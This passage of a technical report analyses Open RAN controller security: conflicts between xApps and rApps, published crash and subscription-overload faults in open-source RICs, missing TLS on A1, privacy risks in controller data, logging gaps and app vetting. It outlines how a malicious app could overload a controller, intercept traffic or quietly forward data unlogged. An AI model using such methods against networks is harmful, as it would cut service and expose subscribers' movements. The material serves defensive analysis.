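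Always favouring one app works badly when both have a legitimate goal. Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026), in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, looked for a compromise between an energy-saving xApp and a coverage xApp that requested very different transmit powers for the same cell. Their software tries 21 power levels on a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the network, and chooses the one with the highest score:

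*U* = *T* − *wP*

Here *T* is total throughput, *P* is the power used, and *w* is the weight the operator gives to saving energy. The software keeps comparing the twin's predictions with the network's results. If the errors grow too large, it stops using the twin and returns to the setting that has worked best so far.

In simulation, the researchers gave the twin a figure for the neighbouring cells' power that was wrong by a factor of ten. Their method kept throughput at about 64 megabits per second, compared with 53 for a method that kept relying on the twin. The "live" network in this test was the same simulator with the correct figure, and the twin was accurate while the software learned its fallback setting. Real twins may be wrong from the start and in more than one way. The method also covers only direct conflicts.

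Conflicts become harder to find as operators add apps. Wadud and colleagues estimate that 20 xApps adjusting five shared parameters create about 10,000 possible interactions to check in each control interval. In their simulations, machine-learning models classified conflicts with nearly perfect accuracy and 3.2 times faster than fixed rules did. They trained the models largely on artificial conflicts, because real networks rarely produce examples of every type.

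Cinemre and colleagues instead trained a scheduler to choose which xApps should be active at any moment. In their simulation, the scheduler gave a higher total data rate than letting conflicting apps run together, and suppliers did not have to retrain their apps.

### Can conflict control tell accident from malice?

*Open RAN Security* (2022), a survey of threats, describes a malicious xApp that tries to deny service by making radio decisions that conflict with the base station's own. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's threat catalogue also covers conflicts between xApps and an E2 node.

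The methods above cannot identify such an attacker. They record which app changed which parameter and what happened next, and a malicious app can leave the same record as a benign app with a different goal. PACIFISTA's distance is symmetric, so it measures how much two apps conflict but not which one is at fault.

The operator can stop the immediate damage without knowing the cause, because blocking one of the conflicting apps ends the conflict. The next step does depend on the cause. A benign app may need only a different setting, but the operator has to remove a malicious one and investigate its access to data. One clue is whether an app's commands fit its stated purpose. An energy-saving app that keeps raising the power of an empty cell deserves a closer look even if its commands conflict with no other app's.

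Sandbox testing can miss harmful behavior that doesn't occur during the test, which matters much more for malice than for accidents. PACIFISTA relies on the developer's list of the parameters an app controls. The sandbox also logs parameters that are not on the list, so it could reveal undeclared changes if the app makes them during the test. An app whose malicious code stayed dormant until after the test would get a harmless profile.

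Conflict control can also miss a harmful app if no other app's commands contradict it, as when Riggio's biased rApp is the only one setting policies for a slice. Finding the bias requires comparing the app's behaviour with its past behaviour or with the service that users receive.

### Priority as a privilege

Giving one app priority creates a privilege that an attacker can abuse. In the test by Sultana and colleagues, the controller rejected the even-split app's commands whenever they conflicted with the favoured app's. If the favoured app had been malicious, the controller would have carried out its commands and rejected the even-split app's corrections.

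In PACIFISTA, priority can decide whether an app runs. The software first accepts the apps that conflict with no others, then considers the rest in order of priority, leaving out any that would conflict too strongly with those already chosen. A malicious app with high priority could therefore keep legitimate apps off the network without attacking them. When an operator adds apps to a running network, Brach del Prever and colleagues count the existing apps as already chosen, so an existing app can keep out a new one with higher priority.

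The operator assigns these priorities, so suppliers cannot set their own. However, suppliers have a commercial reason to ask for a high priority, and an intruder who takes over an app gains its priority along with its other permissions. Sharma and colleagues point out that the existing priority schemes give operators little guidance on how to rank apps, especially when the apps' goals change.

An operator can reduce the risk by limiting what an app's priority covers. For example, an energy-saving app might take priority over other apps in setting transmit power in certain cells at night, but not in controlling handovers. Almohammedi and colleagues also describe an earlier system, Safety Copilot, that checks AI-generated commands against fixed safety limits before the network carries them out. These limits can apply to every app, whatever its priority. They would stop an extreme command, but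 a small, steady bias like the one in Riggio's experiment could stay within them.

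## How sound is the controller software, and do operators run it?

Researchers have found serious but ordinary faults in open-source controller software. Several let a single xApp cut the near-RT RIC off from the base stations it controls, and few have a publicly recorded fix. The danger to subscribers today is harder to judge. Large operators have started to run non-RT RICs in commercial networks, but the near-RT RIC, where researchers have found most of the faults, still seems largely confined to laboratories and trials. There appear to be no publicly known attacks on a RIC in a commercial network.

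### How a software fault stops the loop

An xApp's model can act only if it receives measurements and its commands reach the base station. In O-RAN SC's near-RT RIC, measurements arrive at the E2 termination, the gateway to the base stations, and a message router then carries them to the xApps. The E2 Manager manages the connections to the base stations, and a subscription manager handles the xApps' requests for data.

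If the gateway or the router crashes, the control loop stops. Even an xApp with an accurate model, hardened against every known form of evasion, then receives no data and cannot send commands.

A fault can also misroute the loop's messages while leaving the loop running. *Endless Subscriptions* (Klement, Brighente and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack in which Tseng and colleagues corrupted the near-RT RIC's internal routing table. The attack was possible because the routing services did not verify each other's identity. Misrouted messages may take longer to notice than a crash, since every component is still running.

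Base stations are supposed to keep serving phones when the near-RT RIC fails, but open-source base stations did not always do so in the excess-subscription tests described below.

### Weak checks in O-RAN SC's near-RT RIC

Salim and Lin, in *Open RAN*, report work by the National Taiwan University of Science and Technology with the security companies Trend Micro and CTOne. The researchers looked at what a malicious or badly written xApp could do to E2, and found three weaknesses in O-RAN SC's software:

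- The E2 termination handled some messages incorrectly and crashed. Either an xApp or an E2 node could cause the crash.
- The E2 Manager had a management function with no access control, which any xApp could use to shut down all E2 services.
- An xApp could pose as the E2 termination on the controller's internal network, so that E2 traffic passed through the xApp.

In the third case, the xApp might be able to read data meant for other apps. Tighter permissions on the shared data layer would not prevent this, because the xApp would intercept the messages before they reached it. Salim and Lin expect phones to stay connected in all three cases, though with worse network performance. They also say a non-malicious xApp could cause some of the same failures because of a programming mistake.

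The first weakness has an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-41628* (2023), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 7.5 out of 10 and lists the G-Release as affected (O-RAN SC labels its releases with successive letters). MITRE's *CVE-2023-42358* (2024) records a denial-of-service fault in the E2 Manager of the same release. This is probably the second weakness, although neither source makes the connection.

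Recorded Future's *CVE-2023-40997* (2023) describes a buffer overflow in version 4.9.0 of the message router's library, which means the program could write more data than its allotted memory could hold. GCVE's *O-ran-sc E2 G-release* lists at least two more crash faults in the E2 termination, both published in April 2024 and both affecting the later I-Release.

### Overload through too many subscriptions

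Klement and colleagues tested what happens when a malicious xApp sends more valid subscription requests than the near-RT RIC can handle. They write the condition for failure as

*δ* > *ξ*

where *δ* is the number of requests that arrive in a given time and *ξ* is the number the controller can process in that time. The attacker could be the xApp's supplier, another operator that shares the network, or an outsider who has taken over an honest xApp.

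The researchers tested O-RAN SC's near-RT RIC and FlexRIC, another open-source controller. Seven of the eight main open-source O-RAN platforms they identified are built on one or both of these controllers.

FlexRIC collapsed within seconds. Restarting it did not help, because it immediately began processing the backlog of messages from the attack. Normal operation returned only after the researchers also restarted the central and distributed units, which in a real network would disconnect every phone those units served. The result was the same when the researchers replaced the emulated units with srsRAN, an open-source base station.

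With O-RAN SC's H-Release, the simulated base station crashed after about 22 seconds, and the E2 Manager crashed about 4 seconds after the base station restarted. The researchers had to redeploy the whole controller without the malicious xApp. The I-Release did not crash, but new base stations often failed to connect, and failures became more common as the number of requests rose. Any base station that restarted during an attack, for example after a routine update, would face the same risk.

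Klement and colleagues write that a successful attack prevents new phones from joining the network, but their measurements do not establish this. The researchers recorded processor load and the state of the base station's connection, not the service phones received.

*VOTA* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the effect on users. The paper is about sharing radio test equipment and uses the subscription attack as one of two demonstrations. The researchers ran FlexRIC with a base station that exchanged real radio signals with a phone. The attack crashed the base station, and the phone's upload and download speeds fell sharply. A second base station on the same computer was unaffected.

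In this case the attack did cut off service, because the base station itself failed and could not carry on without the controller. However, the set-up was simple, with a single program doing the work of the central and distributed units and sharing a software container with FlexRIC. A commercial base station that limits incoming requests might keep running.

Liu and colleagues call this a protocol vulnerability, which would mean that every product following the E2 specification has it. Klement and colleagues' results suggest that much depends on the software, since three versions of two controllers failed in three different ways. FlexRIC, for example, stopped because its developers had programmed it to shut down on certain errors. That makes faults easier to find during development but also lets an attacker cause an outage by triggering one of those errors.

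Klement and colleagues fixed this in software by limiting how many subscriptions each xApp could hold at once, and FlexRIC then stayed up. The check added only about a hundredth of a millisecond to each request. It works only if the controller can tell which xApp sent a request, so they recommend authenticating xApps. They also recommend limiting how fast each xApp can send requests.

### Missing protection on A1

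The encryption and authentication required on A1 protect a network only if the software supports them and the operator switches them on. Villa and colleagues cite a study by Thimmaraju and colleagues, who used their testing tool to show that A1 policy servers often lacked two basic protections, TLS and OAuth. TLS encrypts a connection and can verify who is at each end, and OAuth limits what each caller may do. The servers included those of O-RAN SC and µONOS, an open-source near-RT RIC.

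A second study they cite showed that when the controllers do not enforce TLS, an intruder on the network between them can read A1 traffic or change the policies in it. Unlike the attacker in Riggio's experiment with biased policies, this intruder does not need a malicious rApp, so checks on app suppliers would not help.

### Have developers fixed these faults?

| Fault | Affected software | Public record of a fix |
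|---|---|---|
| Faulty message handling in the E2 termination (CVE-2023-41628) | O-RAN SC G-Release | None listed |
| Denial of service in the E2 Manager (CVE-2023-42358) | O-RAN SC G-Release | None found |
| Buffer overflow in the message router (CVE-2023-40997) | Library version 4.9.0 | General advice to patch, with no fixed version named |
| Subscription overload (CVE-2024-34034) | FlexRIC 2.0.0 | First fix failed; the researchers' own limit worked in tests |
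| Subscription overload (CVE-2024-34035) | O-RAN SC H-Release | Under investigation in 2025 |
| Subscription overload (CVE-2024-34036) | O-RAN SC I-Release | Under investigation in 2025 |
| Missing TLS or OAuth on A1 | Policy servers of O-RAN SC and µONOS | None found |

A fault marked "None listed" may have been fixed, because developers sometimes repair code in a later release without anyone updating the vulnerability databases. OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-41628* (2023) says that no remediation is available yet, but its last recorded change dates from 2024. An operator using a product built on this code would have to ask the supplier or test the product to find out whether the fault remains.

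FlexRIC's history shows why testing is worthwhile. Its developers acknowledged the overload and released a change, but the attack still worked when the researchers retried it. The researchers then sent the developers their own solution. By that time, according to Klement and colleagues, some unnamed customer projects were already using the vulnerable design.

### What the vulnerability counts measure

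In September 2026, Villa and colleagues published the broadest count so far, a graph that covers known vulnerabilities in open-source O-RAN software as well as threats, attacks and defences. It has more than 350 nodes and 1,250 connections. Users can search it to find, for example, components with many listed threats but no published attack.

The graph contains 27 CVE entries. By the researchers' count, fuzzing found 18 of the 20 that they credit to research papers. Fuzzing tests software by automatically sending it huge numbers of unusual inputs and recording which ones make it fail. For a network protocol, the testing tool often changes parts of valid messages, because most programs reject random data at the first check. The tester does not need to suspect a particular fault beforehand.

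The figure of 18 out of 20 is uncertain because Villa and colleagues credit 23 of the 27 entries to research papers elsewhere in the paper, which would lower fuzzing's share from 90% to 78%. All 18 come from two papers, and three people account for 24 of the 27 entries, so the record largely reflects what a few researchers chose to test and how.

The choice of method also affects which kinds of fault appear. The researchers sorted 21 recorded weaknesses behind these vulnerabilities:

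| Type of weakness | Number |
|---|---|
| Memory safety, such as writing outside the reserved memory | 11 |
| Exhausting processor time, memory or other resources | 5 |
| Internal checks that halt the program on unexpected input | 3 |
| Missing authorisation | 1 |
| Poor validation of input | 1 |

Fuzzing is good at finding memory faults because they tend to crash the program, and a crash is easy to detect automatically. A server that accepts a command from an unauthorised app keeps running normally, so a basic fuzzer would probably miss the fault. Altering messages would not have revealed the subscription overload either, since every request in that attack was valid. Because so much of the record comes from fuzzing, memory faults would probably appear to be the most common weakness in this software even if they were not, though they may well be.

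Villa and colleagues recommend writing new components in memory-safe languages such as Rust or Go, which prevent a program from reading or writing outside its own data. This would address about half of the recorded weaknesses, but it would not add missing permission checks or limit the number of subscriptions.

The graph also shows where researchers have not looked:

| Part of O-RAN | Threats in WG11's catalogue | Experimental studies in the graph |
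|---|---|---|
| Near-RT RIC | 77 | 25 |
| Non-RT RIC | 75 | 1 |
| Cloud platform that hosts O-RAN software | 72 | 0 |
| SMO | 48 | 0 |
| Distributed unit | 47 | 1 |
| A1 | 8 | 2 |
| R1 | 7 | 0 |
| E2 | 2 | 6 |

The near-RT RIC has 25 times as many studies as the non-RT RIC, although the two have almost the same number of listed threats. Villa and colleagues attribute the gaps in research mainly to access. Anyone can download a near-RT RIC and copy a published test set-up, whereas a realistic SMO or cloud platform is expensive and hard to reproduce. They also suggest that academics are drawn to the AI side of O-RAN, and advise them to study neglected components such as the distributed unit instead of producing "redundant ML adversarial examples".

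A zero in the last column means only that no study met the researchers' criteria. They collected papers from leading conferences and keyword searches, kept those with a working demonstration or an experiment, and looked up vulnerabilities only for open-source software. A supplier's private test of a commercial SMO would not be counted. O-RAN SC's non-RT RIC, SMO and AI/ML framework have no recorded CVEs, but hardly anyone has published tests of them, so this is weak evidence of their quality.

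Counts of attacks and defences can differ even when they come from the same set of papers. The team used a language model, GPT-5, to extract attacks and defences from 35 papers, and compared the results with a list made by hand. The model found 51 of the 54 items on that list and proposed 74 more. Of these, 29 were genuine findings that the human readers had missed. Most of the others split one attack or defence into several parts, or listed items such as untested recommendations. Only three were plain errors.

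### Who runs a non-RT RIC?

AT&T is the clearest example of commercial use. In July 2025, RCR Wireless News reported that the US operator was running an outside developer's rApp in its live network (*AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform*). Converge Digest describes this as the first time any supplier had shown a third-party rApp influencing an operator's production network.

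AT&T is working with Ericsson to use this platform, which combines an SMO and a non-RT RIC, across its entire network, according to ABI Research's *Progress Update on the AT&T Open Ran Network*. Converge Digest reports in a later, undated update that the platform is still "being deployed", so it may not yet cover the whole network.

Two other large North American operators have chosen different suppliers. The Mobile Network's *Telus heads towards a RIC future with Samsung* reports that the Canadian operator Telus planned to start using Samsung's non-RT RIC in one area in early 2026 and extend it during the year. Telus expected to run about 20 rApps in 2026 and another 20 in 2027, some written by Samsung, some by outside developers and some by Telus itself. It is unclear whether the launch went ahead on time. The same article says that Verizon has used a RIC platform from Qualcomm, which has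 supported rApps from Samsung.

Elsewhere, operators seem to be at earlier stages. TelecomLead's *MWC 2026* (2026) reports that Vivo was testing Ericsson's rApps in Brazil. An older article, Total Telecom's *Open RAN automation*, reports that Swisscom was deploying an SMO and non-RT RIC and that Deutsche Telekom was planning its own SMO framework.

More outside developers are building rApps. Ericsson's directory lists over 60 rApps, according to Converge Digest, and *From rApps to autonomous networks* (Pearce, 2026) describes one that Forsk and Rimedo Labs built together for Ericsson's platform. But a listed app is not necessarily running in a network. According to TelecomLead, the research firm Omdia noted in 2026 that many suppliers claim to offer rApps but only a few have shown them in production with O-RAN interfaces.

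Surveys suggest that adoption of Open RAN as a whole is modest. In Brown's *Open RAN Operator Survey* (2026), 13% of respondents said their company was actively deploying O-RAN's architecture and interfaces in its production network. That is about 11 people, some of whom may work for the same operator. The survey's sponsors, 1Finity and Qualcomm, both sell to this market and helped write the questions. GSMA Intelligence's *Open RAN as 2026 looms* found that 22% of operators were in the initial phases of deployment, almost the same as the 21% it reported for open networking technologies in 2019.

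These figures probably understate the reach of non-RT RICs, because an operator can use one without buying Open RAN base stations. Telus's platform also controls Samsung's traditional equipment. In the survey Brown analysed, half the respondents expected to turn their existing automation software into an SMO for both traditional and Open RAN sites within three years. A compromised rApp could therefore affect far more of a network than its Open RAN sites.

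The market is also growing. RCR Wireless News' *SMO/RIC-based RAN automation gains momentum (Reader Forum)* (2026), a November article by the market research firm SNS, says that operators are moving to this kind of automation as they modernise their 5G networks or replace suppliers. SNS expects spending on SMO and RIC platforms and their apps to rise by 40% a year through 2030, nearly quadrupling in four years. Total Telecom quotes an earlier SNS forecast of growth of more than 125% a year between 2024 and 2027.

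Some automation in commercial networks may not involve a RIC. *AI-RAN cases start to stack (Telco Diary)* (Blackman, September 2026) describes systems at Rakuten Mobile and T-Mobile that adjust the network automatically within limits set by people. These systems show that operators accept automated control, but they are not evidence that either company runs O-RAN's controllers.

### Who runs a near-RT RIC?

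There is much less evidence of commercial near-RT RICs. The announcements from AT&T and Telus concern the non-RT RIC and its rApps. Bernard Bureau, who is responsible for wireless strategy at Telus, told The Mobile Network that the company was only watching the near-RT RIC, because it did not see the market for xApps "developing meaningfully".

One obstacle is that a near-RT RIC needs base stations that support E2, so the operator depends on its equipment supplier. Omdia's undated article *Unleash the 5G power* reports that the leading suppliers were preparing to accommodate non-RT RICs. Their views on near-RT RICs ranged from treating them as work in progress to rejecting them entirely, and the suppliers argued that they could best provide the fast functions themselves.

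Research on the fast loop is still at an early stage too. *Enabling Real-Time AI in O-RAN* (Obiuwevwi, Rechowicz and colleagues, July 2026) notes that many researchers have studied AI for radio networks, but fewer have measured a model running inside a near-RT RIC on a live testbed. The unnamed customer projects that use FlexRIC suggest that some near-RT RICs operate outside laboratories, but there is no public figure for how many there are or how large they are.

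It is also unclear how many of the known faults affect commercial products. Ericsson, Samsung and Qualcomm sell their own platforms, and a fault in O-RAN SC's code affects their customers only if a supplier reused that code or made the same mistake. A supplier writing its own software could easily omit limits on subscriptions too, but would be less likely to repeat a specific memory error.

### Why has nobody reported an attack?

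The public record contains demonstrations but apparently no attack on a working commercial RIC. An assessment that OpenCVE added in September 2024 rates exploitation of CVE-2023-41628 as proof of concept, meaning someone has shown how to use the fault but there is no evidence of real attacks. The assessment is two years old and covers only one fault in one open-source release.

Attackers may have had few targets, or few people may have been looking for attacks. How much weight each explanation deserves depends on the controller.

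For the near-RT RIC, a lack of targets is the more convincing explanation. Researchers have examined it closely and found many faults, but few operators seem to use one. Most published attacks also require a malicious or compromised xApp, and there is little sign of a commercial market where such an app could spread.

The lack of scrutiny is more worrying for the non-RT RIC. AT&T plans to use one across a national network, yet the graph by Villa and colleagues contains only one experimental study of this controller and none of the SMO around it. Outside researchers cannot easily obtain the commercial platforms. Exposure may still be fairly low, because operators choose which rApps to install and few third-party apps have reached live networks. Exposure will rise if Telus and others install dozens of apps from several developers.

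An attack could also have happened without anyone recognising or reporting it. If subscriptions overloaded a controller, engineers might blame a software bug. Operators can report an incident to a regulator without telling the public. Whether operators could identify an attack afterwards depends largely on what the controllers recorded.

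## What do the controllers' data reveal, and what goes unrecorded?

The data the two controllers receive can show where a phone goes, how much traffic it carries and roughly what kind of traffic it is. Yet an operator may have no record of which app received those data or passed them on. Riggio's 2026 experiment on this risk shows less about individual people than he suggests, but the controllers handle more personal data than he tested.

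### What each controller receives

| | Near-RT RIC | Non-RT RIC |
|---|---|---|
| Main source | E2 | O1, through the SMO, and sources outside the radio network |
| Type of data | KPMs, signal readings, some connection messages and handover events | Performance counters, fault alarms, configuration records |
| Finest detail | One phone, or one flow of its traffic | Usually a cell or a piece of equipment, sometimes a phone's location |
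| Usual interval | Short enough for loops of 10 milliseconds to 1 second | Minutes |
| Reach | The cells connected to that controller | Up to the whole network |
| History | Recent | Months or years, if the operator keeps it |

Phone-level KPMs include throughput, data volume and delay. An xApp can also receive copies of the messages a phone sends to set up its connection. Mayhoub and colleagues call these messages highly sensitive because they may reveal a phone's identity and location.

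The near-RT RIC doesn't normally receive the internet addresses in a phone's traffic, so an xApp can't look up which websites someone visits, but it can infer the kind of traffic. In a study by Groen and colleagues that Mayhoub and colleagues describe, an xApp used 17 KPMs to sort phones' traffic into four categories, including broadband and machine-to-machine communication.

The non-RT RIC, the slower controller, can hold personal data too. Over the A1 interface, it can send the near-RT RIC "enrichment information", context that the radio network does not have. The only type that O-RAN's specifications explicitly define is the location and velocity of phones.

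### One measurement, three uses

Phones regularly report the signal strength of nearby cells. A traffic-steering xApp uses these readings to choose a phone's next cell. A security xApp can use them to find a false base station, as Huang and colleagues did in work covered by Mayhoub and colleagues. The readings also indicate roughly where the phone is, because signals weaken with distance.

Another xApp in the survey detects signalling storms, in which many devices flood the network with connection requests. It recognises groups of devices by the timing correction each one needs, which depends on the device's distance from the antenna. If the operator withheld these corrections to protect privacy, the xApp could no longer detect the attack this way.

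### How data without names identify someone

Suppose an archive replaces each phone's identity with a random number. Phone 4071 is in a village cell at night, in a cell beside a hospital during the day on weekdays, and in a cell next to a sports hall every Thursday evening. A colleague who knows the owner's routine could identify the phone, then look up everywhere else it has been. Giving the phone a new number each day would help only partly, because the routine would repeat.

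Cell totals reveal less about individual users because they usually combine many phones. But a rural cell may have only one active phone at 3 a.m., and the cell's traffic counter then measures only that phone's traffic.

A trained model can also leak personal data. Mayhoub and colleagues list attacks that reconstruct training records from a model's outputs or its internal numbers. A model trained on the SMO's archive could therefore expose some of that archive after the operator moves the model to the near-RT RIC.

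### An experiment with three levels of access

Riggio gave an rApp on O-RAN SC's non-RT RIC software three levels of permission over R1. He measured how long it took to reconstruct what he calls a phone's "mobility signature" and averaged the results over ten runs of 24 emulated hours.

| Permission | Data the rApp received | Average time to reconstruct the pattern | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
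| Minimal | Load of each cell | Treated as infeasible | None |
| Moderate | Load and handover records | 14.3 hours | 12.1 to 16.5 hours |
| Broad | All O1 data, including summaries of phones' behaviour | 4.7 hours | 3.9 to 5.5 hours |

The pattern is a grid with a row for each cell and a column for each hour of the day. Each entry is the cell's handover success rate in that hour. Riggio wrote the grid as one long list, *a*, and compared it with the true list, *b*, using cosine similarity:

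cos(*a*, *b*) = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / ( √(Σᵢ *a*ᵢ²) × √(Σᵢ *b*ᵢ²) )

The result is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions. He counted 0.85 or more as a successful reconstruction.

This pattern does not identify an individual, and an attacker could not use the grid to follow a particular phone. A handover success rate is the share of attempted handovers that worked, counted across all phones. It also hides the number of attempts, because 98 successes in 100 attempts give the same rate as 9,800 in 10,000.

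The threshold of 0.85 is also easier to reach than it sounds, because success rates are never negative. Even two long lists of unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Real success rates are mostly close to 100%, so their similarity would be even higher unless Riggio's rescaling spread them out.

The timing supports the same conclusion. The grid has 24 hourly columns, but the rApp with broad access reached the threshold after 4.7 hours, when it had data for only about five of them. Riggio filled in missing entries by interpolation, so the match probably depends a lot on how similar the hours are. He doesn't explain why broad access was three times faster than moderate access, which already included the handover figures that make up the grid.

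The emulated movements may not have been typical of people either. Riggio says the source was recordings of LTE drive tests, but the only specific dataset he cites covers taxis in Rome. Both involve vehicles on the road all day, without the nights at home and days at work that make a person easy to recognise.

Riggio did not observe a reconstruction attempt fail under minimal access. He treated reconstruction as infeasible because the rApp never received the handover success rate. Withholding a field prevents an app from copying it, but load figures can also reveal movement. For example, someone could follow a crowded train by watching load rise in one cell after another along a railway line.

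He also calculated the entropy of the data at each level, which rose from 0.31 with minimal access to 0.56 and then 0.89. He concludes that broad access gives an almost complete picture of the network within a day. But entropy here only measures how evenly the readings are spread over the combinations of values that occurred. It tends to rise as fields are added, because with eight fields almost every reading is a new combination, whether or not it concerns a person.

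In a 2025 study that Riggio cites, Wu and colleagues showed more directly that a malicious rApp could eavesdrop on streams of performance data in the non-RT RIC without detection. To measure the danger to individuals, researchers would need to repeat Riggio's test with phone-level KPMs or the location data that A1 can carry.

### Copies that leave no trace

An rApp on O-RAN SC's platform can register once to receive new data at a set interval, such as every minute. An intruder who has taken over the app can forward a copy of each delivery without making extra requests, so a monitor that counts requests would not detect this. According to Riggio, the software does not log individual deliveries, so investigators could not establish afterwards what the intruder had received.

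Traffic between apps is also hard to monitor. Riggio describes a hypothetical network in which twelve rApps from eight suppliers share one platform. The intrusion detector checks traffic between the platform and the outside world but covers little of the traffic among the apps. If a hijacked app requests data from another app, the request looks like normal cooperation. Two malicious apps on the same computer can also signal to each other by varying how heavily they use the processor, without sending any message that the platform could log.

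The near-RT RIC has a similar gap. Salim and Lin reported a weakness that lets an xApp intercept other apps' data by posing as the gateway to the base stations. A log of database access would contain no sign of this theft.

Riggio warns that a supplier whose rApp runs at several operators could combine data from all of them, while each operator could monitor only its own network.

### What must operators log?

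Riggio writes that O-RAN's specifications do not require the detailed logs of R1 data access that an operator would need to investigate such a theft. However, according to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's summary of its February 2026 requirements, they do require collecting security logs from every O-RAN element and recording anomalous events. Each entry must include the time and the identity of the element that produced it. Operators must also restrict access to the logs and protect them from alteration.

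The summary does not rule out the gap that Riggio describes, because it does not list routine delivery of data to an authorised app among the events to log. Each log entry identifies the element where the event arose, which could be the SMO rather than the rApp that received the data. The mandatory alarms and counters cover abnormal use of computing resources, attacks on authentication and floods of traffic, so an app that quietly forwards the data it normally receives might trigger none of them.

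Operators have wanted better logs for years. Deutsche Telekom's published Open RAN priorities included recording, forwarding and protecting the SMO's event logs among the topics covered for an earlier release. Continuous security monitoring is still in development, and a 2025 WG11 workshop concluded that it would need standard ways to report events to operators' different monitoring systems.

An operator that writes these rules into a contract should name the version, because ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025) reproduces version 9.1, while the O-RAN ALLIANCE had reached version 14.0 by February 2026. Software can also lag behind the rules. Riggio ran his experiments on O-RAN SC's G-Release, which is several releases old, and a commercial platform may log more.

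### Tracing a bad decision

Even complete security logs may not explain why a model made a harmful decision. Suppose an xApp moves 40 phones into a cell that is already full. Engineers would need different records to check each possible cause:

| Possible cause | Records needed |
|---|---|
| False measurement | The values the xApp read, the E2 node's original report, and reports from neighbouring cells |
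| Faulty or backdoored model | The exact version of the model and its inputs, so that engineers can rerun the decision |
| Biased policy | The policy in force, its earlier versions, and the rApp that wrote it |
| Another app's wrong prediction | Which app wrote each value to the shared data layer, and when |

If the xApp's inputs differ from the E2 node's report, someone or something altered them on the way. If they match, the node may still have sent false figures, so the engineers should check them against the neighbours' reports. If the inputs were accurate and the model still chose the full cell, the engineers should examine the model and the policy.

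Mayhoub and colleagues recommend labeling O-RAN data with its origin and time, and checking apps' predictions before other apps reuse them. Policies need the same records and checks. In O-RAN SC's software, an rApp uses the same type of request to create a policy and to change one, so an auditor cannot find the changes just by searching for that type of request.

The amount of data is manageable. An rApp that issues a policy every second produces 86,400 policies a day, and ten such apps produce 864,000. Riggio mistakenly gives 864,000 as the figure for each app, but still considers the storage manageable with modern databases.

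These records could also determine who pays for damage that an rApp causes. Riggio notes that it is unclear whether the operator, the platform's supplier or the app's developer is liable, and each could plausibly blame the others.

### Giving apps less to read

The simplest protection is to give each app only the fields it needs. Riggio estimates that checking the permission for every R1 request adds 2 to 10 milliseconds, which hardly matters in a loop that takes more than a second. Setting and updating the permissions takes more effort, and narrow permissions can make an app less effective. Without handover records, for instance, an energy-saving rApp might not detect that phones are losing their connections when it switches off a cell.

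Encryption can let an app use measurements it cannot read. Lin, Bhargav and colleagues (2024), in *ZT-RIC*, applied this idea to an xApp that detects jamming. The first layer of the xApp's neural network multiplies the measurements, *x*, by fixed weights, *w*, and adds up the results:

*z*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

In their design, the base station encrypts *x* before sending it. A trusted key centre gives the xApp keys that reveal the sums *z*ᵢ but not the individual measurements. The rest of the model then processes the unencrypted sums. The method handles only whole numbers, so the researchers converted the measurements and weights to whole numbers from 0 to 255.

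| Measurements per decision | Accuracy of original model | Accuracy of rounded model | Time for the whole loop with encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 97.1% | 97.2% | 0.109 seconds |
| 50 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 0.244 seconds |
| 100 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 0.527 seconds |

Rounding did not make the detector less accurate, but the protection slowed the loop. Encrypting the data and running the model took between 56 and 474 milliseconds, and the rest of the loop took 53 milliseconds in every case. All three versions finished within 1 second, but none would meet a 100-millisecond limit. The paper's abstract reports the slowest version, although the one with 50 measurements was just as accurate and took less than half as long.

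The prototype gave less protection than the design because Lin and colleagues, for convenience, ran the encryption inside the near-RT RIC. Unencrypted measurements therefore still crossed E2 and entered the controller. Lin and colleagues tested only one xApp. The key centre would be an attractive target for attackers, and they leave a design without one to future work.

Their privacy argument is also incomplete. The xApp obtains 30 sums from 50 measurements, too few to calculate all 50 exactly. But network measurements tend to rise and fall together, so 30 sums might be enough to estimate them well, which the researchers did not test. The key centre must also limit how many keys it issues, because an app with enough different sums could recover the measurements.

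This encryption, like IPsec on E2, does not stop a compromised base station from sending false KPMs. Alimohammadi and colleagues note that ZT-RIC and similar defences do not check the meaning or integrity of live data. Encryption could also hinder such checks, because a detector that compares reports from neighbouring cells would need either readable data or its own keys.

The O-RAN ALLIANCE also lists differential privacy among its mandatory AI security measures. This technique adds random noise so that no single subscriber's data has much effect on a result. It suits network-wide statistics and model training better than traffic steering, where an xApp needs accurate readings for a particular phone.

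### Better monitoring creates more data to steal

KPMs summarise activity over a period, so they can hide short events. According to Mayhoub and colleagues, Wen and colleagues argued in 2022 that KPMs were not enough for reliable security analysis and proposed more detailed data. Such data would help an operator detect attacks, but an intruder who gained access to the detector could also use it to track subscribers.

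Audit records differ in how much they reveal. A log of which app received which fields, for which cells and when, contains no measurements, so an operator could keep it for a long time at little risk to subscribers. The inputs behind each decision are much more sensitive. If an xApp steers individual phones, an archive of its inputs and commands also records where those phones went.

An operator could limit the danger by deleting the inputs after a few weeks. But attackers can activate a backdoor months after planting it, and a small bias in an rApp's policies might go unnoticed for just as long. By then, the inputs engineers would need to find the cause could be gone.

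## How does an operator decide which apps to trust?

An operator can check who supplied an app, whether anyone has changed it since, and what it is allowed to read or command. These checks don't prove that the app will behave well, so O-RAN's rules combine checks before installation with permissions that limit the damage it can do afterwards. The rules are weakest once an app is running. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's security certificate so far covers only radio units.

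### From delivery to removal

The same package rules apply to xApps and rApps. Most of the steps below come from version 9.1 of WG11's security requirements, which ETSI published in June 2025.

| Step | What happens | What the operator learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component list | The supplier lists the software parts inside the app | Whether the app contains a part with a known fault | Undiscovered faults, and harmful code the supplier wrote itself |
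| Signature | The supplier signs the package and the SMO checks it | Who signed it, and that nobody has changed it since | Whether the signed code is safe |
| Testing | The supplier tests the app, and the operator scans it for known vulnerabilities | Whether it has the faults they looked for | What dormant code will do later |
| Onboarding | The operator adds its own signature and stores the package | That it approved this exact package | Whether it was right to approve it |
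| Identity | The platform ties a unique identifier to the app's credentials | Which app's credentials came with a request | Whether an intruder controls the app |
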